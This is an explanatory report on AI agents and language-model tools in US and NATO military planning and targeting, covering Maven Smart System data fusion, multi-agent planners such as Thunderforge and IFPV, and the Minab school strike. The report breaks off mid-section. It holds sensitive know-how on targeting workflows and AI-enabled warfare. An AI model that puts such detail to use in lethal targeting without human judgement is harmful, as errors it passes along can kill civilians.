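# AI agents in military headquarters planning and battlefield coordination, and how reliable they are

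## Military staff work and what an AI agent is

A military commander's staff is the group of officers who gather information, prepare plans and write orders. Their work is a large part of command and control, which is how a commander directs forces and learns what they are doing. AI agents in military headquarters are programs built on large language models that take on work the staff used to do by hand: gathering reports, analysing a mission, drafting and comparing plans, matching weapons to targets, and passing tasks to units.

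Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) found more evidence of military intentions and purchases there than in any other country. Drinkall also noted British trials of language models for training and intelligence, and a Chinese push to bring AI into military planning. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the AI-related part of the US Department of Defense's budget request for fiscal year 2027 is $58.5 billion, which covers far more than headquarters software.

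### Why staff work is slow

In a brigade headquarters, which commands several thousand soldiers, one officer runs intelligence and another runs operations. Others handle supply, communications and personnel, and specialists such as the engineer, the artillery officer and the lawyer work alongside them. An executive officer keeps everybody on schedule. The staff does the preparatory work for the commander's decisions, then turns those decisions into orders.

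Reading alone takes a planning staff hours. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models analyse a mission, using ten packets that planning experts wrote to imitate those a staff receives. Each packet holds ten to twelve documents, including intelligence summaries, lists of forces, a country study, legal annexes and the order that starts the planning. The packets run from 36,000 to 243,000 characters, or very roughly 6,000 to 40,000 words, and the experts deliberately left some reports unconfirmed and some figures inconsistent.

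Coordination probably takes more effort than reading, because each section's answer changes another section's. If the engineer finds that the best crossing site has soft banks, the operations officer needs another route, the artillery needs other firing positions, and the fuel has to go somewhere else. There may also be too few people to do this work. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a handbook on planning at the division (the level above a brigade), reports that division staffs struggle to fill their planning cells and to understand what each cell is for.

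In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the American staff, a 200-year-old Napoleonic design, is too slow for modern war and should be replaced by smaller staffs equipped with AI. They say AI now shortens some decisions from days to minutes. The Pentagon's own AI office paid for the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells planning agents to the Pentagon, so the claim needs support from someone with less at stake. Scale AI staff also wrote most of *MA-Bench*. The department has been more cautious in public, and the Congressional Research Service found no statement that it intends AI to shrink the armed forces overall.

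The wish for speed draws on the work of John Boyd, an American military theorist who described air combat in the Korean War as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. US doctrine took from him the lesson that the side which completes the cycle faster tends to win. As Drinkall retells the lesson, the winning side tends to be both faster and more accurate, but enthusiasts for speed can easily leave out the accuracy.

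### A river crossing in 48 hours

In an invented example, a division headquarters orders one of its brigades to secure a river crossing within 48 hours so that the rest of the division can follow. Enemy infantry holds the far bank, with artillery behind it and a reserve some distance away.

Suppose the assault itself needs twelve hours, which leaves 36 for planning and preparation. By an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters uses a third of the available time and leaves the rest to the units below it. The brigade staff therefore has twelve hours to produce its order, and any delay reduces the time left for every unit below. Its battalions have 24 hours, of which they keep eight, and so on down to platoon leaders, who also need time to rehearse.

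US joint doctrine, which covers operations involving several services, divides planning into seven steps called the Joint Planning Process. A brigade would use the Army's own version, which has the same steps in the same order under slightly different names. The chapters of the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* follow that order.

Planning starts with *initiation*. The division's order arrives, the executive officer draws up a timetable, and the operations officer sends the battalions a warning order, a short notice that a river crossing is coming, so that they can fuel vehicles and start moving before they know the plan. More warning orders follow as the commander makes decisions.

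The next step is *mission analysis*, in which the staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The intelligence officer describes the river, the roads and the enemy. The operations officer lists the tasks, including those specified in the order (secure the crossing) and those only implied by it (clear mines from the approach road, bring the bridging company forward), and the staff marks the few that are essential. The staff also writes down what the brigade must do, such as finish by hour 48, and, with the lawyer's input, what it must not do, such as shell the hospital on the far bank.

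The staff then has to separate facts from assumptions. The width of the river is a fact if somebody has measured it, while the estimate that the enemy reserve needs six hours to reach it is an assumption, and the commander will want to know as soon as it proves wrong. The staff adds the risks and finally restates the mission in a single sentence. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues chose this step for their test because every later step depends on it, so a missed point or an assumption mistaken for a fact carries through the whole plan. For example, a briefing slide at hour four might present the six-hour estimate as a fact, and by hour ten the artillery's ammunition plan would depend on it.

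In the third step the planners develop *courses of action*, which are candidate plans for carrying out the mission. The brigade's planners might come up with three: force a crossing at the old bridge, where the road is good and the enemy is waiting; cross by boat at night at a bend six kilometres north; or pretend to do the first while doing the second. For each plan they sketch which battalion goes where and when, and the engineer and the supply officer say whether it can physically be done.

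Then the staff *analyses* each course of action, usually by wargaming it. The operations officer makes a move, the intelligence officer answers as the enemy would, the operations officer responds, and someone records any problems. For example, they might find that the track to the northern bend crosses a marsh and the bridging trucks would arrive four hours late. The next step, *comparison*, scores the remaining plans against criteria the commander cares about, such as speed, expected losses and how much can go wrong before the plan fails. For *approval*, the commander can pick one plan, combine two or send the staff back to work.

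The last step is *writing the order*. According to the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a 2020 guide for staff officers, an order describes the situation, the mission, the commander's intent and how the operation should unfold. It also states which units are under whose command, gives each unit its tasks and adds the instructions that keep units from interfering with one another. When something changes, the staff issues a fragmentary order, which covers only the change and may go out by voice first. The guide also says that a good plan helps people act well when events depart from it. This makes planning software harder to evaluate, since a document can fill in every heading and still not give people that help.

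Tired staffs tend to cut corners on detail. The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on preventable mistakes, describes a battalion rehearsal at Hohenfels, a training area in Germany. After the planners had agreed on a quick scheme and left, four company commanders stayed behind to fill the remaining gaps and divide the objective among themselves. Their superiors never heard what they had decided, and did not know how their own battalion would take a built-up area at night in driving rain. The lowest levels of command have the least time to plan. The U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (2025) notes that lieutenants train with planning periods of four to eight hours, but after a fragmentary order they may get one or two, while short of sleep and unsure where the enemy is.

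### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs alongside the plan and consists of finding, identifying, approving, striking and assessing a target. American manuals divide the cycle in several ways, some with more phases than others, but the work is much the same.

A drone spots vehicles in an orchard two kilometres beyond the far bank of the river. The intelligence section compares the images with radar tracks of incoming shells, concludes that the vehicles are guns rather than farm machinery, and works out their exact position. The artillery officer proposes a weapon. Before anyone fires, the staff must consider the law of armed conflict, whose principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects, and estimate what the strike would do to the farmhouse next door. The commander, or an officer the commander has authorised, approves or refuses the strike. If it is approved,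 friendly artillery fires and the drone returns to check the result. If the enemy battery has moved, the cycle begins again.

The cycle can take days for a bridge or a depot. For an artillery battery that fires and drives off, staff have only minutes, and the steps they rush are the checks in the middle of the cycle.

### How an agent works

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. It answers a question by predicting the answer one piece at a time. By itself it cannot look anything up, so it can draw only on the patterns it learned in training and the text it is given.

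An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools, memory and permissions, to carry out a multi-step task with little prompting. The tools are other programs, such as a map database or a route calculator. The memory is a record of what the agent has done so far, and the permissions determine which tools it may use and what it may use them on.

Say the brigade's engineer asks an agent which of three sites the bridging company can span. The agent has finished with the first site. One turn of the loop then goes like this:

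1. *Read the situation.* The surrounding software gives the model a block of text: the engineer's question, the warning order, a list of available tools and the result for the first site.
2. *Choose a tool.* The model produces a short structured request that names the terrain database and the second site. "Choosing" means no more than this; the model only ever outputs text.
3. *Receive the result.* An ordinary program checks that the agent has permission, runs the query and adds the answer to the record: width 85 metres, current 1.2 metres a second, survey eleven months old.
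4. *Continue or stop.* The model runs again on the longer text. It may request this week's river-gauge reading, move on to the third site, or write its answer and end the task.

The loop does not require the agent to request the gauge reading. An agent that skips this step can give the engineer a neat table containing "85 metres", and unless the survey date is included, the engineer cannot tell that the number predates the spring floods. For bigger jobs, orchestration software divides the task among several agents, passes results between them and determines when to ask a human.

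### Chatbots, agents, decision support and autonomous weapons

People often confuse these four terms, partly because "chatbot" and "agent" describe how a piece of software works, while "decision-support system" and "autonomous weapon" describe its role in a decision.

A chatbot replies when a person writes to it, such as when a lieutenant pastes in the brigade order and asks for a summary, and the person does whatever comes next. An agent takes intermediate steps itself, as in the bridging example. A decision-support system informs or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. It may contain an agent, a chatbot or, like a screen that plots enemy positions, no language model at all. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It need not contain a language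 model either.

So an agent can change category without any change to its underlying model. While it drafts courses of action for the brigade commander, it is decision support. If it has permission to send tasks straight to the battalions, it is no longer just decision support, but it is not yet a weapon. If it can pick targets and release fire on them, it is part of an autonomous weapon. Drinkall similarly distinguishes chatbots that advise, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot carry them out, and agents with authority to act, and argues that the long debate over killer robots has drawn attention away from the first two.

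Decision support also covers a wide range of software. Drinkall separates software that gathers and displays battlefield data from software that proposes what to do, because the second kind shapes which options a commander sees. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department's strategy documents leave responsibility for decisions with military leaders and authorised personnel. Whether that holds for a given system depends a good deal on its permissions.

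### From Maven to agents

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone video automatically. It grew into the Maven Smart System, now the US military's main software platform for combining intelligence, targeting and operational data. By the end of 2024 language models were running on classified networks. According to Drinkall, Anthropic's Claude became available for classified use through Amazon and Palantir that November, and Scale AI's Defense Llama, a military adaptation of a Meta model, dates from the same month. In March 2025 a team of Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft won Thunderforge, the first contract for planning agents. That summer the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop agents for military work, and in January 2026 the department announced Agent Network, a programme to build agents for tasks from campaign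 planning to strikes.

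## How the platforms combine data from many sources

An AI agent can work only with data that other software has already gathered and put into a readable form. In the US military, the Maven Smart System increasingly does that job. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the platform in detail. Parts of the explainer rely on unpublished Palantir documents, so outsiders cannot check those parts.

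Before Maven, analysts moved between disconnected systems and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, has said people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. These figures are his recollection, but other officials describe the same problem. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems.

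### One report's path through Maven

Suppose the brigade at the river crossing uses Maven, and its drone has just filmed the vehicles in the orchard. CSIS describes Maven's feeds, image labels and shared map, but not how the software converts formats or matches reports to objects, so the example follows common data integration practice for those two steps.

The platform takes in the video along with the time, the aircraft's position and the camera's direction. Other feeds carry satellite images, ground radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports that in 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026,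 gives a figure of more than 150 inputs.

Many sensors use their own data formats. One feed might give positions as map grid references and times in local time, while another uses latitude and longitude and universal time. Conversion software rewrites each report into the same few fields, such as what was seen, where, when and how certain the report is. Information without a matching field goes into a free-text remarks box or is lost. For example, there may be no field for a drone operator's comment that the vehicles could be farm machinery.

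The next step is matching, in which the software looks for an object already in its database at about the same place and time. Radar has tracked incoming shells back to the orchard, so the database contains a possible firing position there, and the software attaches the video to it. If nothing matched closely enough, the software would create a new object. Matching depends on an ontology, a list of the kinds of object a database can hold (batteries, bridges, units) and the ways they can connect. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO improved the ontology in its own version during 2025 so that AI models could use it.

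*Labelling.* A computer-vision model, trained on images to recognise objects, then searches the video for military equipment. It draws a yellow box around each vehicle it identifies, and a person confirms or rejects the label. People alone could not keep up with the images. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company collects in a day.

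The labels are often wrong. Air Force Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time overall. A single rate like this combines missed guns with tractors mistaken for guns, and it changes with conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

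The confirmed label appears on a map that the whole headquarters shares. Probasco notes that Maven can restrict data according to a user's role and security clearance, so an allied liaison officer might see the symbol for an artillery battery but none of the reporting behind it.

The intelligence officer now asks a language-model assistant about enemy artillery near the crossing. A search program retrieves the relevant records and gives their text to the model, which writes an answer from them. Instead of the video itself, the model may receive only a line or two stating that an artillery battery is in the orchard. That text will include the words "one image, unconfirmed" only if every earlier step preserved them.

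### What the language-model tools add

Palantir connects language models to Maven through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS bases its description of the layer's tools on the unpublished documents. Maven Threads lets people upload documents and work on them, so an officer could load the division's order and ask which tasks fall to the brigade. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have access to an organisation's own information and tools, so it comes closest to a full AI agent. Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build and release functions that run on a language model, such as one that reads every patrol report and picks out mentions of bridges. The documents also describe a feature that helps staff work out which intelligence they may release to allies.

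Most claims about how much this helps come from insiders. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both numbers without explaining how either was calculated. Sean Batir, who was Maven's technology chief at the same agency, told Manson that the models can process thousands of detections and find patterns over time.

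The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports an interview with the AI chief of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. The chief said that specialists on the command's operations floor built about 33 applications in two weeks and connected them through Maven. One summarises diplomatic cables that might affect access to bases or airspace. Another summarises the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a task that used to take four or five people hours. The team ran its agents with AI Hivemind, a Palantir orchestration product, and about half of the early applications remain in use. All of this is one official's account, with no independent confirmation of the time saved and no information on how accurate the summaries are.

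Maven's language tools have so far run on Anthropic's Claude, which President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using after a contract dispute. Palantir says its software works with many models, but a different model may omit different details, so staff who have learned where one model's summaries tend to go wrong would have to learn the new model's errors after a switch.

### Users and results

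Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Palantir first gave the prototype to a small set of users at the major commands in 2021. By May 2025, Maven had more than 20,000 users, according to CSIS. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. This growth fits Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would become about 50,000 in January and 127,000 in September.

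It is less clear how often all these people use Maven. The Marine Corps says some 5,500 Marines used it in one month of summer 2026, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Corps has since bought access for all its commands. Terrill also cites officials' estimate that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day.

The best-known result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that Probasco's team studied through interviews and by attending one event in June 2023. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the Iraq war that began in 2003, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. However, soldiers in an exercise fire at practice targets, while the Iraq cell worked in a real war. The comparison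 also concerns efficiency, so it is decent evidence that Maven saves labour but little evidence that it makes fewer mistakes.

### NATO's version

NATO bought its own Maven system on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement from its communications agency, NCIA. The purchase took six months from the first outline of requirements, and NATO told DefenseScoop that it was among the fastest in the alliance's history. The system serves Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations.

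Staff can also build their own tools on the platform. In November 2025, NCIA (2025) described a week-long competition at the command's headquarters in Belgium, where five teams, chosen from 31 proposals, developed software for it. Rozouvan reports that NATO had put more than 50 applications into use by the end of that year. NATO keeps the data on its own servers, and the platform can run models from the French company Mistral and from Meta, which gives NATO a wider choice of models than the US version has had.

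On 22 June 2026, NATO's Maven Smart System reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability, meaning it met all of the command's requirements. It also has security approval to run on NATO's classified network. There is little evidence about how well it works. *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, mentions extensive testing but gives no error rates. In the one test it describes, Maven helped run an exercise by automating the scenario script and the opposing side's responses, which reveals little about how well it combines real intelligence.

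### How honest data goes wrong

Combined data can mislead a staff when a record is out of date, even if no enemy has planted false information. On 28 February 2026, two US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Free Press Journal reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. According to Just Security, a preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from outdated intelligence. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. It became a school with its own fence between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target.

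The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and entered them in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

Maven's builders set out to connect separate systems, and some of its users seem to have assumed that they had succeeded. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reports that staff at Central Command expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. A platform can show a correction only if somebody has connected it to the tool that holds the correction.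 Until then, a ten-year-old record may look much like a recent one on the map.

Matching can also make one object appear twice. Suppose the drone locates the guns in the orchard to within 20 metres, the radar's estimate may be off by 150 metres, and the two positions are 120 metres apart. If the software merges only reports within 100 metres of each other, the map shows two batteries. The staff then holds back ammunition for guns that do not exist, and one symbol stays on the map after a successful strike. Raising the limit to 200 metres would fix this case, but any increase also makes the software more likely to merge separate batteries, such as two at opposite ends of the same orchard. Movement makes matching harder, because when a battery fires, drives off and is detected somewhere else an hour later, the software has to work out whether it is new.

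The software can also count the same information twice, even when it matches reports to the right object. For example, a farmer might tell both a patrol and an allied intelligence service that there are guns in the orchard. The two reports arrive through separate feeds with different authors, formats and times. The software correctly attaches both to the orchard, and the two reports behind the map symbol look like confirmation, even though both came from the same farmer.

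Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. It is simplest with odds:

odds after the report = odds before × how much likelier the report is if the target is real

Suppose the intelligence officer starts with a 20% chance that the guns are there, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each report is four times likelier if the guns are real. If the reports are independent, both count:

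1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, which is **80%**

If both come from the farmer, the second report adds nothing:

1/4 × 4 = 1, or even odds, which is **50%**

Counting cases gives the same result. If 20 of 100 such orchards contain guns, and the farmer reports guns in 80% of the orchards that have them and 20% of those that do not, he will report 16 real batteries and 16 false ones. His reports are therefore right half the time. A second, independent source with the same record would confirm about 13 of the real batteries and 3 of the false ones, so about 80% of the confirmed reports would be right. If the farmer repeats his own reports, he confirms all 32, and still only half are right.

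Staff often will not know whether two reports share a source. If there is an even chance that the second is a copy of the first, the same numbers give 60%, which is closer to the figure for a copied report than to the 80% for independent ones. Adding feeds makes copies harder to spot because the same observation can arrive by more routes.

Uncertainty can also disappear when a person or program shortens a report. The original might read, "Four vehicles under netting, possibly artillery, one image, not confirmed." A battalion summary might shorten this to "possible artillery in orchard", and the brigade's version to "artillery in orchard". Human staffs have always done this, because summaries must leave something out and hedges are easy to lose. Software produces summaries faster and more often. At Transportation Command, four or five people used to spend hours on the daily summary, and they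 read the underlying records as part of that work.

If the assistant saves its morning summary to the database, an evening search may return both the summary and the original report. The farmer's single remark then appears to come from two sources, and the summary's wording is more certain than his.

### Safeguards, and what they cost

Provenance is the record of which source a piece of information came from, when, and how it was changed. If the platform showed this record beside each claim, the intelligence officer could see that both reports about the orchard came from one farmer, or that the evening's confirmation came from the morning's summary. It would also help identify duplicate objects, because anyone who doubted the second battery could check the two measurements.

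The software has to record provenance when data comes in and keep it through every conversion, which is hard when the data includes decades of manual entries. Displaying provenance also takes up screen space, and reading it takes time. Secrecy is another obstacle, because an officer cleared to read a report about guns may not be cleared to know that a particular farmer supplied it. One solution is to give every source an arbitrary number, so that people can see that two reports share a source without learning who it is. This works only if all the agencies involved use the same number for each source, and intelligence services are reluctant to compare lists of informants.

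Rozouvan reports that NATO's version complies with two alliance standards, STANAG 4774 and 4778, which cover how to write a secrecy label and how to bind it to a piece of data. A secrecy label does not show who saw the guns or when, although similar tags could. For the US version, CSIS does not address whether Threads or Agent Studio shows a source beside each statement, and this may be hard for outsiders to establish. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office that supports Maven the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems, 2026). *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the office to share information as its predecessor had.

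Expiry dates address stale records by giving each kind of information a lifetime, perhaps an hour for a mobile gun and a year for the use of a building, after which someone must check it again. The US military had something similar before the Minab school strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency".

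Software could block an expired target instead of only warning about it, but analysts would then have to keep up with the checks. If each check took an analyst an hour, a thousand targets would need 125 eight-hour shifts, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. The expiry period also has to run from the last observation of the target. If each revalidation restarts it, a record can stay valid indefinitely without anyone taking a new picture. In a July 2026 letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine complained that the school continued to pass revalidation as a military target despite the analyst's concerns.

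Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. According to Zee News, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the feature had already found some anomalies. Its value depends heavily on how many inconsistencies it misses and how many of its warnings are false. After many false alarms, staff will probably dismiss the next warning.

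The software can store each report's confidence rating in a separate field and copy it into summaries, so that a label such as "unconfirmed" does not depend on how a language model words the summary. This is harder when a summary merges several reports. If the software uses the lowest rating among them, nearly everything is marked "low" and people stop looking at the ratings. If it uses an average, the result can hide one weak report on which the rest depend. Different agencies may also mean different things by "probable". Including the ratings also makes summaries longer, so they save less time.

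Neither CSIS nor NATO's announcement mentions whether Maven's summaries keep unconfirmed reports marked as unconfirmed. A headquarters could roughly test this in an afternoon by giving the assistant twenty unconfirmed reports and counting how many its summary still marks that way.

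## How agents divide up a plan, and how errors carry through it

Early planning software of this kind used one language model to produce the whole plan. COA-GPT, which US Army researchers published in 2024, gave a model a description of the mission and got back several courses of action within seconds. Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) still described COA-GPT as experimental. Many newer designs use teams of agents instead of a single model.

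A single model can easily produce a plan that reads well but does not work. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual faults, including clashing actions, physically impossible manoeuvres and breaches of resource limits. Developers hope that several agents with narrower jobs will make fewer of these mistakes, or at least that one agent will catch another's.

### One order, several agents

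Suppose the brigade at the river crossing had a multi-agent planning system. Published designs differ, but a composite of them would work roughly like this:

1. *Reading the order.* One agent receives the division's order and fills in a record of the tasks, the deadline at hour 48, the ban on shelling the hospital, and the facts and assumptions.
2. *Drafting.* A second agent receives that record and a map. It returns three courses of action, each a timed list of which battalion goes where.
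3. *Simulating.* A third agent rewrites each course of action as input for a combat simulator, runs it, and passes on the estimated chance of success, losses and duration.
4. *Criticising.* A fourth agent compares the drafts with the simulation results and writes objections, for example that the bridging trucks will reach the northern bend four hours late.
5. *Repeating or stopping.* The orchestration software sends the objections back for another draft, or it stops and shows the plans to the staff.

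In this design, the drafting agent does not receive the division's order. If the first agent leaves the hospital out of the record, the later agents cannot account for it. The simulation agent receives the enemy reserve's six-hour arrival time as a number in a field, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. Every agent could receive the full order instead, but planning packets are long, and each agent might then overlook something different.

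*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype of such a team. The prototype writes part of an operations order for army training, using a fictional Pacific campaign in which students act as the staff of a division. An orchestrator agent works out what information it needs, requests it from a helper agent, and uses the answer to choose its next step. Each helper holds one kind of information, such as the list of units, and answers only from that.

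The models had trouble with terrain. When the team described the map in words, they confused directions and failed to connect obstacles with movement. Full map images did not solve the problem because they contained too much irrelevant detail. The prototype therefore uses a program to draw a simplified map with only the relevant units and obstacles. Another program turns the map into a network of points and finds possible routes through it, so the language model only has to choose among routes that exist.

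Hans and colleagues also sort the parts of a scenario by how much human attention each needs. A person must check where the software places the units over time, but the software can write the paragraph describing their movement by itself if its inputs are accurate. Those inputs come from the unit positions, so if the reviewer misses a battalion on the wrong side of a river, the paragraph will repeat the error in correct military language.

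### Thunderforge

Thunderforge, the planning project from March 2025, applies this approach to much larger plans. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, runs it. According to Defense One (2025), the system should help Pacific Command and European Command develop campaigns, allocate resources across a region and assess strategy. Scale AI leads the project. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which excerpts an IEEE Spectrum magazine report, says Microsoft supplies the language models and Anduril the modelling.

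Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes a design with three layers. A planner types a question in plain English, agents turn it into calls to a simulator, and the simulator runs validated models of combat and supply. The agents then write up the results, and other agents can rerun the simulation with some variables changed. The design also includes agents that criticise a plan from the viewpoint of different military domains, such as sea or air, and flag weaknesses the planners missed.

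One of the first simulators that Scale is connecting is SAFE-SiM, a Pentagon research project that models operations from the seafloor to space. Specialist analysts now have to set up most such models, and a run can take days. Scale says that staffs often drop this kind of modelling first in a crisis. If so, even an imperfect way for ordinary planners to run a simulator could be valuable, since the alternative is often no simulation. The tools may also save time on routine work. The Maritime Executive's *Indo-Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning* cites the hundreds of hours that staff officers spend collating supply data on old computer systems.

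Pacific Command tried some of the tools in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, probably Pacific Sentry, in which the headquarters faces a simulated enemy each year. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) quotes Bob Stephenson, an official at the command, as saying it was the first time they had used online AI tools to help. No public results show whether the agents found real weaknesses in a plan or how many false ones they raised.

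It is also unclear how much of Thunderforge works today. In January 2026, Scale said that testing was under way at both commands. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a company blog post from the same month, used the future tense for the system's best-known feature, saying that agents "will be designed to run" thousands of simulations overnight. Scale also acknowledged that plans could not yet update themselves from live sensor data. The latest news comes from *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a Breaking Defense item from October 2026 about a new Scale e-book. The item describes the technology as deployed at both commands and repeats a claim that planners analysed missions 36% faster, but it does not name the tester. A vendor's e-book is weak evidence of how many planners use the system or which features they have.

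Bryce Goodman, who leads the programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, told IEEE Spectrum that a model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through the middle of Australia. A map check would catch that error. Errors that look possible on a map are harder to catch, such as a supply ship that arrives a day before its port is open.

### IFPV's four roles

Researchers at Zhengzhou University in China published IFPV in May 2026, with enough detail to follow a plan from start to finish. In its narrow task, bombers and fighters must destroy a command centre behind layers of air defence on a flat map, and each run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds. A plan is a timed list of flight paths, missile launches and escort duties, which is far simpler than a plan for a brigade's river crossing.

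| Role | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | The commander's intent and the starting positions | Several possible routes |
| Analyst | Each route | Estimated success, losses and time |
| Planner | The routes, the estimates and the limits on resources | A timed plan for all the aircraft |
| Validator | The finished plan | Approval, or a list of broken rules for the Planner to fix |

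The Validator is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules, so it does not misread plans the way a language model can, but it can catch only errors that someone has written a rule for. It will reject a plan that has an aircraft carrying 12 missiles fire 14, but it may accept one that sends the aircraft along a predictable route into an ambush.

To find the second kind of fault, approved plans are tested in a simulator against an opponent that reacts. The opponent is a small language model the researchers trained on flight paths from the simulator. It predicts where the aircraft will go and directs fire at them, while the attacking side must follow its plan without changes.

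IFPV's main results are a 19.4% rise in mission success and a 41.7% fall in cost, compared with asking one model for a plan in a single step. The rise in success is relative, from 72% to 86%, or 14 percentage points. Both rates come from tests against a simple opponent without the predictive model. The cost figure counts only lost aircraft, which fell from an average of 2.28 to 1.33 per run. The paper's cost formula also includes ammunition, and the number of missiles fired fell by only 18%.

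Against the trained opponent, IFPV's plans succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 49% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is decent evidence that dividing up the work helps, at least in this simulator, but almost four in ten of IFPV's plans still failed.

Huang and colleagues also removed one agent at a time. Success against the simple opponent was 73% without the Planner and 77% without the Analyst. Without the Pathfinder it was 65%, worse than the single model working alone. The Analyst and Planner still did their own jobs, but they apparently could not make up for poor routes at the start.

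The choice of test opponent mattered even more. In the easier scenario, Gemini succeeded in every run when a general-purpose model, GLM-5, played the defence, but in only 48% of runs against the trained opponent. The GLM-5 averages are consistent with as few as a dozen runs, so the 100% is rough, but the gap is very large. A staff that tested its plans only against GLM-5 would have been far too confident in them.

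An opponent with a trained predictive model can be a weaker test of a plan than one without. In one comparison, a plan succeeded in 62% of runs against a defence with no predictive model, and in 90% against a defence whose model had learned to treat all aircraft as equally important. Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys misled the model. When they trained it to give more weight to bombers, the plan's success rate fell to 53%.

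They also asked a language model and human experts to rank seven plans on paper, then ranked the same plans by their results in simulation. The experts' order matched the simulation except that they swapped the top two. The language model did worse. It put one plan in fourth place that led to severe losses in the simulation and came sixth. Seven plans are too few to prove much, and the simulation is only a stand-in for a real battle. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using one language model to judge another's plan from the text alone.

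### What is known about Chinese work

IFPV is Chinese research on automated planning. Its authors list university and civilian research affiliations, and they published their code. The work therefore shows what Chinese researchers can build, but it provides very little information about what the Chinese military uses.

Public claims about military use are mostly second-hand. Scale AI says that Chinese writers describe a "command brain" for AI-based battle planning and that its development is well under way. It also describes experiments using models such as DeepSeek in wargaming, planning and logistics. Scale sells the American counterpart and stands to gain if China is seen as a threat, though it also says that many Chinese systems remain immature and hard to integrate. Its account is not especially careful, since it refers to a "Sino-Soviet war of 1979" when China's war that year was with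 Vietnam.

Secrecy makes such claims hard to check in any country. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a South Korean design that matches AI tools to each planning step, from reading the order to wargaming. They note that public evaluations of complete systems are limited, and their own paper is a proposal.

### Three designs for a smaller staff

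Most of these systems fit agents into the existing planning steps. In their CSIS study, Jensen and Strohmeyer go further and propose three ways to redesign the staff around the agents.

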